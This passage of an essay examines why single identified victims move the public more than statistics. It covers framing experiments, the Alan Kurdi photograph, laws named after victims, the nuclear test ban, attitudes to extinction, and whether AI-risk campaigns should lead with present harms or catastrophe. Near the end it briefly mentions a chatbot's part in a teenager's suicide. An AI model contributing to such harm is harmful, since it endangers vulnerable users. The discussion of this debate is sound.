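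This result matters less to a charity than to a campaign for higher welfare spending, because a donor may help a poor family whatever she thinks caused its poverty. The campaign's most moving material, the story of one struggling mother, might make viewers wonder why she didn't finish school. But Iyengar found no such effect for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy whether they saw one jobless worker or a report on the national figures.

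Episodic stories can also increase support for government punishment or military force. Commonweal's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1992), a review of Iyengar's book of that name, reports that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised support for the death penalty and military intervention. This fits Small and Loewenstein's finding that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one. Viewers may look for faults in the victim if a story has no villain to punish.

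The police were to blame in the story that McEntire and colleagues used, because they were keeping the victim awake, whereas the law itself caused the harm in the experiment in *Framing Persuasive Appeals* (Gross, 2008). Gross gave people a newspaper column arguing against mandatory minimum sentences, which require judges to impose at least a fixed term. Some read a general argument, while others read one of two versions about a woman given a harsh sentence under the policy.

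The woman's story engaged readers' emotions more than the general argument did, and readers who felt sympathy and pity for her were more opposed to mandatory minimums. But after Gross accounted for the effect that passed through emotion, the general argument was more persuasive.

Her analysis splits the total effect of a story into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of the story on sympathy × effect of sympathy on opinion)

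Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story raises sympathy by 2 points more than the general argument does, and that each point of sympathy adds 0.3 points of opposition to the policy. The extra sympathy then adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points of opposition. If the story is otherwise 0.8 points less persuasive, its total effect relative to the general argument is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points, so the general argument would have worked slightly better. If the story were otherwise only 0.4 points less persuasive, it would produce 0.2 points more opposition than the general argument. A campaigner who measured only her readers' sympathy would choose the story in both cases.

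Readers may have thought the woman was an exception, or that she must have done something to deserve prison, whereas a general argument gives reasons that apply to thousands of prisoners. The calculation depends on an assumption that Gross's experiment couldn't test, because she assigned the columns at random but not the feelings. Readers who already disliked harsh sentences may have pitied the woman more. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to treat sympathy as a measure of political support.

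### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, a three-year-old Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, drowned with his mother and brother as the family tried to cross from Turkey to Greece. A Turkish photojournalist, Nilüfer Demir, photographed his body on a beach. More than 20 million people saw the pictures on social media within about twelve hours. By then, the war in Syria had killed some 250,000 people, and newspapers had been reporting the rising toll for four years.

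Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" jumped in the days after newspapers published the photograph. They fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level.

The best record of what people did comes from the Swedish Red Cross, which had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August. The fund received more than a hundred times as many donations per day in the week after the photograph as in the week before. The table shows the average amount given each day, excluding single gifts of more than a million kronor.

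| Period | Kronor per day | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 times |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 times |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 times |

Donations fell by almost four-fifths between the first week and the second. By the sixth week they were statistically indistinguishable from their starting level, although tens of thousands of refugees were still arriving in Sweden every month. Since the number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold and the total amount rose 56-fold, the average gift must have shrunk by over 40%. The photograph apparently led many people to give a small sum once.

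Some donors kept giving. In August, 106 people signed up to give every month, and in September 1,061 did. The published figure for those who had cancelled by January is 0.02%, which would be less than one person. It probably means 2%, or about 21 people, which is still very few. A charity that asks for a monthly gift while people are upset can keep receiving donations long after the feeling has passed. A political campaign could do the same by signing up members while the public is briefly paying attention.

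It is hard to say how much of the increase the photograph caused. The fund was only a month old, the refugee crisis was reaching Sweden anyway, and journalists covered it far more heavily after the picture appeared in September 2015. Still, the timing makes it hard to believe that the photograph had no effect.

Public opinion followed a similar course in Portugal, where the European Social Survey was already interviewing people when Alan Kurdi died. Heizler and Israeli (2021), in *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration*, compared people interviewed before his death with those interviewed after it, and found that opposition to immigration fell. It hadn't changed detectably in April, when about 1,200 people drowned in two shipwrecks within a week. But opposition returned to its earlier level after little more than a month.

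The contrast between one boy and 1,200 people has the same weakness as the comparison between Lena and a million children. The boy also had a name, a photograph, a grieving father and worldwide coverage, so the contrast doesn't show that a photograph of one child works better than an equally famous photograph of several.

*Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?* (Heizler and Israeli, 2024) examines four sets of answers from the same survey and finds that the change in opinion was limited. After the drowning, people were more willing to admit immigrants and more comfortable having them as colleagues or relatives. But they were no less likely to think that immigrants damage the economy, worsen crime or undermine the country's culture, and they still wanted immigrants to have the same skills. The effect may have faded because people found the arguments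 against immigration as convincing as they had in August.

Heizler and Israeli also describe experiments in which people saw the photograph again while answering questions about policy. In September, it increased support for admitting refugees among people on both the left and the right. By October, participants interpreted even this picture according to their politics. Almost all of them had seen it before, so the experiments measured the effect of a reminder rather than the first shock.

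Shifts in opinion can fade just as fast when there is no victim to pity. Seimel found that the European Union and Turkey's announcement in March 2016 of an agreement to close the main refugee route changed views in Germany of the crisis and of asylum policy. The effects were largest immediately after the announcement and then declined rapidly. The reaction to Alan Kurdi's photograph may therefore have been brief more because of how people respond to news than because of how sympathy works.

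### What governments did about refugees

Politicians responded to the photograph within days. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, said that as a father he felt deeply moved. France and Germany, which had rejected compulsory refugee quotas in June, now proposed them. On 22 September, EU ministers voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from the countries where they had landed, over the objections of Romania, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. President Obama promised to admit 10,000 Syrians to the United States.

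The photograph was not the only reason for the new rules. Angela Merkel had opened Germany to Syrians before the boy died, and hundreds of thousands of people were already walking north through Europe, so governments had to act. The rules also achieved much less than the vote suggested. Including an earlier agreement to share 40,000 people, the EU had promised to relocate 160,000, but member states eventually took about 35,000.

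Canada did more. The boy's aunt lived in British Columbia and had begged the government to let some of the family in, so Canadians could connect his death with a decision by their own ministers. Refugees became a major issue in the October election, and the new Liberal government adopted a programme that resettled about 40,000 Syrians over two years, according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*. Many came through private sponsorship, in which ordinary residents pay for a refugee family's first months and help it settle. In a survey of sponsors by Macklin and colleagues, 83% said the boy's death had "very" or "somewhat" influenced them to take part.

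Those people gave far more than a signature or $2 from an envelope. But the figure relies on sponsors' memories of why they signed up, and because it covers only sponsors, it doesn't show what share of the Canadians who wept at the photograph did anything further. Canada, unlike most countries, already had a scheme that gave people who wanted to help a specific task.

Elsewhere, policy soon reversed. Germany introduced border checks on 13 September, eleven days after the drowning, and Sweden followed in November. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris that month, the US House of Representatives voted to block Obama's plan. The bill failed in the Senate, and the United States reached its target of 10,000 the following summer.

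In March 2016 the EU agreed to pay Turkey an initial €3 billion to take back people who had crossed to the Greek islands. The Turkish prime minister, Ahmet Davutoğlu, said the aim was to "stop the baby Aylans from washing up on the shores", using the Turkish spelling of the boy's name. By his account, crossings had fallen from about 6,000 a day in November to about 130 a day in April. Amnesty objected that Turkey had illegally sent refugees back to Syria. Aegean crossings did fall, but 2,510 people died at sea between January and May 2016, which put the year on course to be the deadliest yet.

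The picture of the dead child made people feel that somebody should act, but it didn't show what should be done. Politicians therefore used it to justify both admitting refugees and keeping them out. Those who wanted safe legal routes to Europe and those who wanted fewer boats could all claim to be preventing the next drowning. A campaign that relies on a picture has to attach its own demand to it before somebody else attaches a different one.

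### Laws with a victim's name

Some campaigns tie their demand to a victim by naming the bill after them. In July 1994, a man with earlier convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka, who lived across the street from him in New Jersey. Her parents said they would have protected her if they had known about his past. About three months after the murder, the state enacted Megan's Law, which required the authorities to tell residents about dangerous sex offenders nearby. Congress passed a federal version in 1996.

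The campaign succeeded on every measure that most campaigners use. The public paid attention, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and legislators changed the law very quickly. It is much less clear that the law protects children. In 2008 Kristen Zgoba and colleagues studied 550 sex offenders whom New Jersey released before and after the law took effect. They found that the law had no demonstrable effect on whether the offenders committed further sexual offences. The counties that answered their survey were spending about $3.9 million a year on the law.

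J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff (2011) compared many American states and separated the effects of registering sex offenders with the police from the effects of telling the public about them. Registration seemed to reduce sex crimes against people the offenders knew, such as neighbours. Notification seemed to discourage people from committing a first offence, but it may have made registered offenders more likely to offend again, perhaps because they had less to lose. Megan's parents had campaigned for public notification, which this evidence supports less clearly than registration.

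The sympathy that gets a law passed may help to explain its faults. Legislators had a few weeks to respond to one terrible case, and a vote against the bill would have looked like a vote against Megan. They also designed the bill around what would have saved her, which may not be what would save the most children. Relatives and acquaintances commit most sexual abuse of children, usually without any previous conviction that a neighbour could look up.

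A law named after a victim can succeed. Ryan White was an Indiana teenager with haemophilia who caught HIV from a blood product, and whose school tried to keep him out. He died in April 1990, and that August Congress passed the Ryan White CARE Act, which pays for the treatment of people with HIV who can't afford it. The programme now serves more than half a million people a year. About nine in ten of its patients have the virus under control, a higher share than among all Americans with a diagnosis. The drugs it pays for certainly work, though the comparison exaggerates the programme's effect because its patients have all sought treatment.

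Most of the people helped by the Ryan White CARE Act are unlike Ryan White. Many Americans in 1990 blamed gay men and drug users for catching HIV, but nobody could blame a child with haemophilia. His story won money for patients who would have struggled to win it themselves. Charity posters similarly show one child to raise money for many, but in politics this works only if the law is written to cover the whole group.

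The effect of a victim's name on the success of such laws is hard to isolate. A bill named after a victim usually also has determined parents, heavy press coverage and someone to blame, and legislators tend to name bills that they already expect to be popular. An experiment could show people the same bill with and without the name, but it would measure only the effect of the label, not the influence of parents sitting in the public gallery. The choice of names also isn't neutral. Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen (2017) found that most of the crime victims American laws were named after were white, although black Americans are much more likely to be murdered.

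### What moves officials

Whether a campaign changes a law or treaty ultimately depends on legislators and diplomats, who rarely take part in psychology experiments. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) tested pressure on real lawmakers by arranging for constituents to telephone a random selection of Michigan legislators before a vote on an anti-bullying bill. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

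This is good evidence that pressure can change votes. The callers' feelings hardly mattered, since a legislator who counts calls learns only that some voters care. It also suggests that a campaign can succeed with a few sympathetic people if they are willing to call. But few voters favour bullying, and legislators may be harder to persuade when an industry is lobbying on the other side.

Officials may also respond to victims directly. Slovic assumes that they go numb in the same way as students, and there is some support for his view that experience doesn't protect them. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel several standard decision problems. In one, the politicians chose between responses to a deadly disease, and their choices depended on whether the options were described in terms of lives saved or deaths, although the outcomes were identical.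 They were no less susceptible to such effects than ordinary citizens. The experiment didn't compare identified victims with statistical ones, so it makes Slovic's assumption more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Two other experiments suggest that officials pay more attention to evidence than campaigners' focus on stories implies. Ross Brownson and colleagues (2011) sent American state policymakers different versions of a briefing about cancer. Legislators found a version based on data from their own state the most useful, while their staff preferred one that combined state data with a story. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited Brazilian mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This is an easy case for evidence to influence policy, because tax reminders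 bring in money and don't depend on sympathy. But the experiment did show a change in what governments did, which most studies of sympathy can't show.

Large death tolls move some officials to press for action. In June 2016, 51 State Department officials who had worked on Syria signed a dissenting memo urging the Obama administration to use military force against the Syrian government. They cited more than 400,000 dead and 12 million people driven from their homes, and called the moral case for action unquestionable. The administration did not change course. It had to consider a possible clash with Russia, the danger to American troops and the chance that an attack would make things worse.

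People who have to defend a decision in public may give extra weight to whichever reason is easiest to defend, which psychologists call the prominence effect. A president who stays out of a war to protect national security will face less criticism at home than one who loses soldiers while trying to save foreigners. He may value the foreigners' lives and still choose against saving them every time. If this is what stops officials from acting, a more moving photograph won't help much, but a treaty that already obliges them to act might, because they can cite it when critics ask why they took the risk.

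## Whether people not yet harmed can move the public

Alan Kurdi, Megan Kanka and Ryan White had all been harmed before anyone campaigned in their names. People trying to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened have no such victim to show. Small and Loewenstein observe that it is hard to raise money to keep people from becoming victims. The money the public sent to Jessica McClure's family might have saved hundreds of children if donors had spent it on preventive health care.

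Future victims lack most of the features that might help an appeal. It is not yet settled who they will be. There may never be any victims, because the disaster may not happen, and if a campaign prevents it, opponents can claim that there was never any danger. The harm may also be far in the future.

Jenni and Loewenstein found that people give priority to dangers that threaten a large share of a group. Extinction threatens everyone, but the finding may not apply to it, because their experiments concerned small groups, such as the drivers at one highway interchange, whom most people could consider from a safe distance. With extinction, there would be no outsiders to feel sorry for the victims, because everyone would be at risk.

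### An audience in danger

The experiments about Rokia and the sick children measured sympathy for other people. Donors in Pennsylvania were not at risk of starving in Malawi. People who hear a warning of nuclear war could be victims themselves, as could their children, so they can feel fear as well as sympathy and have a selfish reason to want the risk reduced. Weak sympathy for statistical victims therefore doesn't imply that the public will ignore a global threat.

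Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on frightening messages and found that the messages had a modest average effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29). They worked better when they also told people how to respond to the danger. But many of the messages concerned health, where people can protect themselves, for instance by giving up smoking, and nobody can protect themselves from a global catastrophe in this way.

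Suppose, hypothetically, that one citizen's campaigning cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Her own chance of survival rises by a billionth, which is hardly enough to justify an evening of stuffing envelopes. But about eight billion other people gain the same billionth, so on average she saves eight lives. She therefore has a good selfish reason to hope that others will campaign, but almost none to do it herself. Self-interest may be enough to make her favour a policy in an opinion poll, which takes almost no effort. A movement that needs her to volunteer probably also needs her to care about other people.

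### Nearly everyone, or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would destroy humanity's future.

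Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British people and 855 Americans a similar question. They changed the war to an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. The table shows how many people thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. It leaves out those who didn't rank extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best.

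| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but humanity has a very long and far happier future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

The low figures in the first row are not a sign of psychic numbing. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills the other 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only the dead should find the first loss four times as bad as the second. Parfit disagrees with the public about whether to count the people who would never be born.

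Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for the dying that they overlook the lost future. The results of the zebra version support this explanation, as do the British results of the sterility version, in which nobody dies. The American sterility result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the explanation is right, a campaigner who vividly describes the dying may increase concern about any enormous catastrophe while making extinction seem hardly worse than the others. This matters less for policy than for philosophy, because measures that would stop a catastrophe from killing everyone would often stop it from killing most people too.

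Besides prompting people to think, the reminder about long-term consequences stated that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and would have no future after the larger one, so some of them may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Schubert suggests in a commentary that lay views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about it. People who have thought about it a great deal answer differently. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people whose main cause was reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Of the 28 who answered the plain version with the expected ranking, 24 thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse. Campaigners are probably wrong to assume that their audience already sees extinction as they do.

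### Sixth out of eight

Most people think human extinction would be bad and that governments should try to prevent it, but they care less about it than about several other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. In 2024 they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

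The two groups answered at different times, but the contrast looks like another case of separate and joint evaluation, in which a cause can seem extremely important until people compare it with others. People's rankings of extinction also varied more than their rankings of any other issue, so the average hides a lot of disagreement. Some people probably ranked it near the top and others last. A campaign may need only those who ranked it near the top, provided they are willing to call their legislators.

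People give extinction low priority even though they think it is possible. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median among 143 people in China was 15%. But the median chance at which they said extinction would deserve top priority was 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese one. Those thresholds are very high, given that even a 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million deaths on average.

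Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked half to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. This comparison cut the median chance of extinction that people required from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some people took a short course in expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome is, multiplied by its probability. Those who took the course gave extinction no higher priority than those who didn't, and their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% for the others. The lesson that Small and colleagues gave donors also didn't increase gifts to statistical victims.

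The researchers collected these answers between July 2022 and March 2024, and opinions may have changed since. There is little other research to compare them with. The Oregon Research Institute began a study of the subject in May 2025, and its project page, *The End of the World*, calls the existing literature "scanty".

People also make mistakes when preventing extinction is their only task. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats. Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% looks like a bigger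 improvement but gives only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. A campaign that frightens the public therefore can't assume that the money will go where it would help most.

### Mary's ankle in 2047

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno tested whether people feel less about suffering simply because it comes later. They told 399 people about a woman named Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either now or 25 years from now. People were less distressed about the future accident (d = 0.23), although they expected it to hurt about as much. The gap was similar in another experiment, in which Mary had trouble breathing (d = 0.28), and only slightly larger when a patient fell ill 200 years from now (d = 0.34).

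Distance in time had much less effect on donations. Coleman and DeSteno let each of 2,448 people divide $20 between themselves and a charity that reduces air pollution, and carried out the choices of five of them. People gave an average of $10.50 when the charity would help those suffering today and $9.89, or 6% less, when it would help those suffering in 200 years.

Campaigners may be able to close the gap in feeling by helping people picture a future victim. In a final experiment, some participants spent thirty seconds imagining Mary's expression and the sounds she made as she struggled to breathe 200 years from now. They felt about as much for her as others felt for a Mary in the present. Nobody did the same exercise for the present Mary, so a vivid appeal about today's victims might still move people more than a vivid appeal about future ones. Breathlessness is also easy to imagine in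 any century, and Coleman and DeSteno concede that the harm from a technology that doesn't exist yet may be much harder to picture.

An imagined victim can also affect how people think about future generations. People who read about Mary having breathing trouble in the future agreed more strongly that the lives of people born decades from now matter as much as lives today (4.3 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to treat 300 people in 50 years instead of three people now, although participants as a whole still leaned towards treating the three.

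Identifying a victim might make up for distance, but the evidence doesn't extend to distance in time. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, gave 214 Israeli students ten shekels each and told them about a gravely ill student from their own department, university or country. When they learned nothing else about the patient, they gave an average of 8.2 shekels to someone in their department and 5.8 to someone elsewhere in the country. When they also saw the patient's initials, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. Two other studies, which asked only about willingness to give, found the same pattern.

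The pattern is tentative because each version had only about 36 readers and the main result was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Kogut and colleagues studied social and physical distance and left distance in time to future research. Their remedy, which uses a patient's initials, would be hard to apply to people who have not been born.

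Ein-Gar and Levontin (2013), in *Giving from a distance*, varied time, but only by weeks or months. They asked 408 people how many hours a month they would spend helping children with homework, starting either the next week or in two months. The longer wait cut the average offer to one particular child from 5.9 hours to 4.0, raised the offer to the centre that organised the help from 2.2 hours to 6.1, and made no real difference for a group of children. An appeal about the future might therefore do better by asking people to support an institution than by inventing a victim. But the delay also changed when the volunteers would have to help, and it was far shorter than a generation.

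Other results point the opposite way from Coleman and DeSteno's. Smith (2024), in *From Ethics to Empathy*, combined 235 results on appeals for good causes. Appeals generally did better when the people in need were physically or socially close to the audience, but greater distance in time seemed to help. Appeals about the future may therefore not always be weaker.

*Responsibility to future generations* (2024) reports surveys in 34 countries in which people expressed concern for future generations, even when this meant some sacrifice in the present. The share who express such concern varies by survey, ranging from 25% to 79% in European surveys from 1988 and 2008 that used different kinds of question about the environment. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) notes that future people can neither return a favour nor take revenge. A politician who ignores them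 loses no votes unless living people object on their behalf.

### Milk, teeth and the test ban

People in the 1950s objected to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, although most of the expected harm lay in the future. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding bombs, and the wind carried the fallout around the world. Scientists expected it to cause additional cancers and birth defects, but nobody would be able to tell those cases from the ones that would have happened anyway. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against the tests from more than 9,000 scientists. Other campaigners found ways to help the public picture these statistical victims as individuals.

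The first people to represent those at risk from nuclear fallout had already been hurt. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll covered a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, in radioactive ash. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. They had reasons beyond sympathy, because contaminated tuna was reaching Japanese markets and Hiroshima had been bombed less than ten years earlier. The sailors had also received a large dose of radiation near an explosion, while most of the people the campaigners were worried about were receiving tiny doses from far away.

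Campaigners in St. Louis found an example closer to the danger the public itself faced. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, behaves like calcium, so it passed from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's growing teeth. According to Missouri Encyclopedia, a group of local scientists and citizens began collecting baby teeth in 1958 to measure the strontium-90 in them. Volunteers ran "Tooth Roundups" in schools, and every donor received a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". By 1969 the group had more than 300,000 teeth.

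The children who gave the teeth were not ill, and most would never become ill from fallout. But the survey found physical evidence of the tests in children's bodies, which an estimate of future cancers could not provide. It also reached parents whose own children drank the same milk, so they could act out of both sympathy and self-interest.

In April 1962 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American campaign group, bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. It showed Benjamin Spock, the paediatrician whose book on childcare was in millions of homes, looking down at a small girl. The headline was "Dr. Spock is worried." The girl was healthy and unnamed. She stood for any reader's child, and the advertisement relied on parents' trust in Spock.

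President Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, used the same idea when he asked the public to support a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He admitted that the number of children with cancer might seem "statistically small to some", but said that even one deformed baby, born long after his listeners were dead, should concern them all. He added that children and grandchildren "have no lobby here in Washington".

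But fallout was only one of the four reasons he gave. He said the treaty might also reduce tension with the Soviet Union, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war the previous October. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in June Kennedy had announced talks in Moscow and promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspection that had blocked earlier agreements, because it banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The military could continue testing underground.

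The tooth survey's influence is easy to overstate. President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing began in 1958, three years before the survey's laboratory opened, although *Missouri Encyclopedia* suggests that the survey and local activism probably contributed to the halt. The results could have had more influence in 1963, when the physician Eric Reiss presented them to the Senate, as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* recounts. The article's most striking figure is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, but nobody could have collected the 1963 children's teeth before the Senate voted.

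The treaty dealt with fallout, which people could find in milk and teeth, but left the larger danger of nuclear war in place. Kennedy warned that such a war could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour, and he admitted that the treaty would not remove a single weapon. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. One reason the treaty addressed fallout but not weapons may be that fallout had recognisable victims and a future nuclear war did not. Another is that governments could stop polluting the air without losing much military strength, but would have lost a great deal of it by giving up their weapons.

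### A weapon banned in advance

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts to study the problem. Campaigners had almost no victims of the weapon to show, so they relied on what doctors knew about people who had lost their sight in other ways. Blindness was also unusually easy to explain, because anyone can get some idea of it by closing their eyes, which is not true of strontium poisoning.

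The threat was close enough to be believable, since a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of several American programmes. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September, a few weeks before governments adopted the new protocol in Vienna. Defence ministries had a selfish reason to agree, because their own soldiers were the most likely to be blinded.

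The ban also restricted armies very little. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. Campaigners could present the ban as an application of the old rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which fits Price's finding about grafting new norms on to accepted ones.

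Landmines had killed or maimed many thousands of people, and campaigners could introduce delegates to some of the survivors. Yet the same conference in Vienna failed to agree on new limits on mines. Armies owned millions of mines and wanted to keep them, whereas few armies depended on blinding lasers. In this case, having identified victims mattered less than how much governments had to give up.

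The laser ban is therefore good evidence that governments can act before people are hurt, but weak evidence that future victims can move the public, because experts and diplomats were mainly responsible for it and few voters heard of it. The test ban is a better example of public concern, but its campaigners could show people that the harm had already begun.

### Whether it is a mistake to favour identified people

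Slovic treats weak concern for statistical victims as a failing that laws should correct. Some philosophers think that identified people have stronger claims. If they are right, part of the public's response is not an error.

Suppose a mining company can spend a sum of money either to rescue a trapped miner who will otherwise die or to buy equipment that cuts the risk of death for each of 1,000 other miners from 0.5% to 0.2%. The equipment would save three lives on average (1,000 × 0.003), so the company should buy it if only the number of lives saved matters.

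The philosopher Johann Frick defends the view that a decision must be justifiable to each person, given that person's prospects at the time. The trapped miner can object to the equipment because he would lose his whole chance of survival. No other miner can object nearly as strongly to the rescue, because each gives up only 0.3 percentage points of safety. Frick treats this as one moral consideration among others, which a large enough number of lives could outweigh. Norman Daniels, who writes about fairness in healthcare, thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much priority identified victims deserve, and he would have public bodies settle such cases through a fair process of deliberation.

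Caspar Hare suggests that there may be no fact about who some statistical victims are, even afterwards. If a city cleans its air, it alters thousands of lives in small ways, and perhaps no particular person can truthfully say that she would otherwise have died. It would be odd if this removed the city's duty to clean the air, since a factory could then escape responsibility for deaths by spreading its poison widely enough.

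Counting only the strongest individual claim gives an absurd answer when the danger is global. A policy that cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. But each person would gain only that one point, so the trapped miner would still have the strongest claim. Almost nobody would choose to rescue him over adopting the policy, so the number of people helped must also matter.

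Parfit speculated that we perhaps ought to give some benefits to living people instead of greater benefits to people who don't exist yet. *The Two-Tier Problem* (2024) discusses a view on which stronger duties come from roles such as parent or doctor, not from the mere fact that someone is alive now. A doctor may owe more to the patient in front of her, but an anonymous philanthropist with no tie to that patient may not. It is debatable whether a government is more like the doctor or the philanthropist, since its citizens are alive and it has promised to protect them.

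These arguments can defend saving one known patient instead of three unknown people, but they don't help someone who values 200,000 statistical lives no more highly than 2,000, because nobody in either group is identified. They also give no reason to care less about Mary's broken ankle just because she will break it in 2047.

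## Whether AI campaigns should lead with present victims or with catastrophe

Campaigners against nuclear tests could point to strontium in children's teeth. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk can similarly point to particular people whom AI systems have already harmed, though these harms are far smaller in scale than the disasters they fear. They disagree about whether to use these cases.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want campaigns to lead with jobs and children. They write that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", and they hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce existential risk. A government that responds to a chatbot's part in a suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could later apply to a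 model that might help someone build a weapon.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lead with catastrophe. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want an international ban on building superhuman AI. Campaigners who share this approach argue that the public has to worry about catastrophe itself and support measures that would prevent it. A parent angry about a chatbot may be satisfied with an age limit, which wouldn't stop a company from training a more powerful model.

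Others think campaigners don't have to choose. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) present evidence that fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues focus mainly on what moves people to act, and Yudkowsky and Soares on what people demand once they do. Both could be right, in which case the popular message would lead to the wrong law, and campaigners would need an unpopular message to ask for the right one.

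### Why a warning of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and may reject messages that contain them. They also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI systems rapidly improving themselves sound unrealistic. Finally, they engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

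These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from research on other topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that they apply to messages about AI. Tannenbaum's review found that frightening messages modestly change people's attitudes and behaviour on average, so a reminder of death can't always backfire.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since millions of people campaigned against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people had lived through the bombing of their own cities. On this account, a campaign about a catastrophe that hasn't happened can succeed if people know of something similar that has.

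They also use Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" were rare even at their peak in late May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk. The British government's AI safety summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian sixteen-year-old. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

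This is suggestive, but Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a huge peak in one term makes the others look flat. People who searched for "AI suicide" may only have wanted to read the news, and those who looked up regulation may only have wanted rules for chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly that August. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the suicide coverage, but their own strategy depends on concern spreading in this way from present harms to larger ones.

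### Last among six themes

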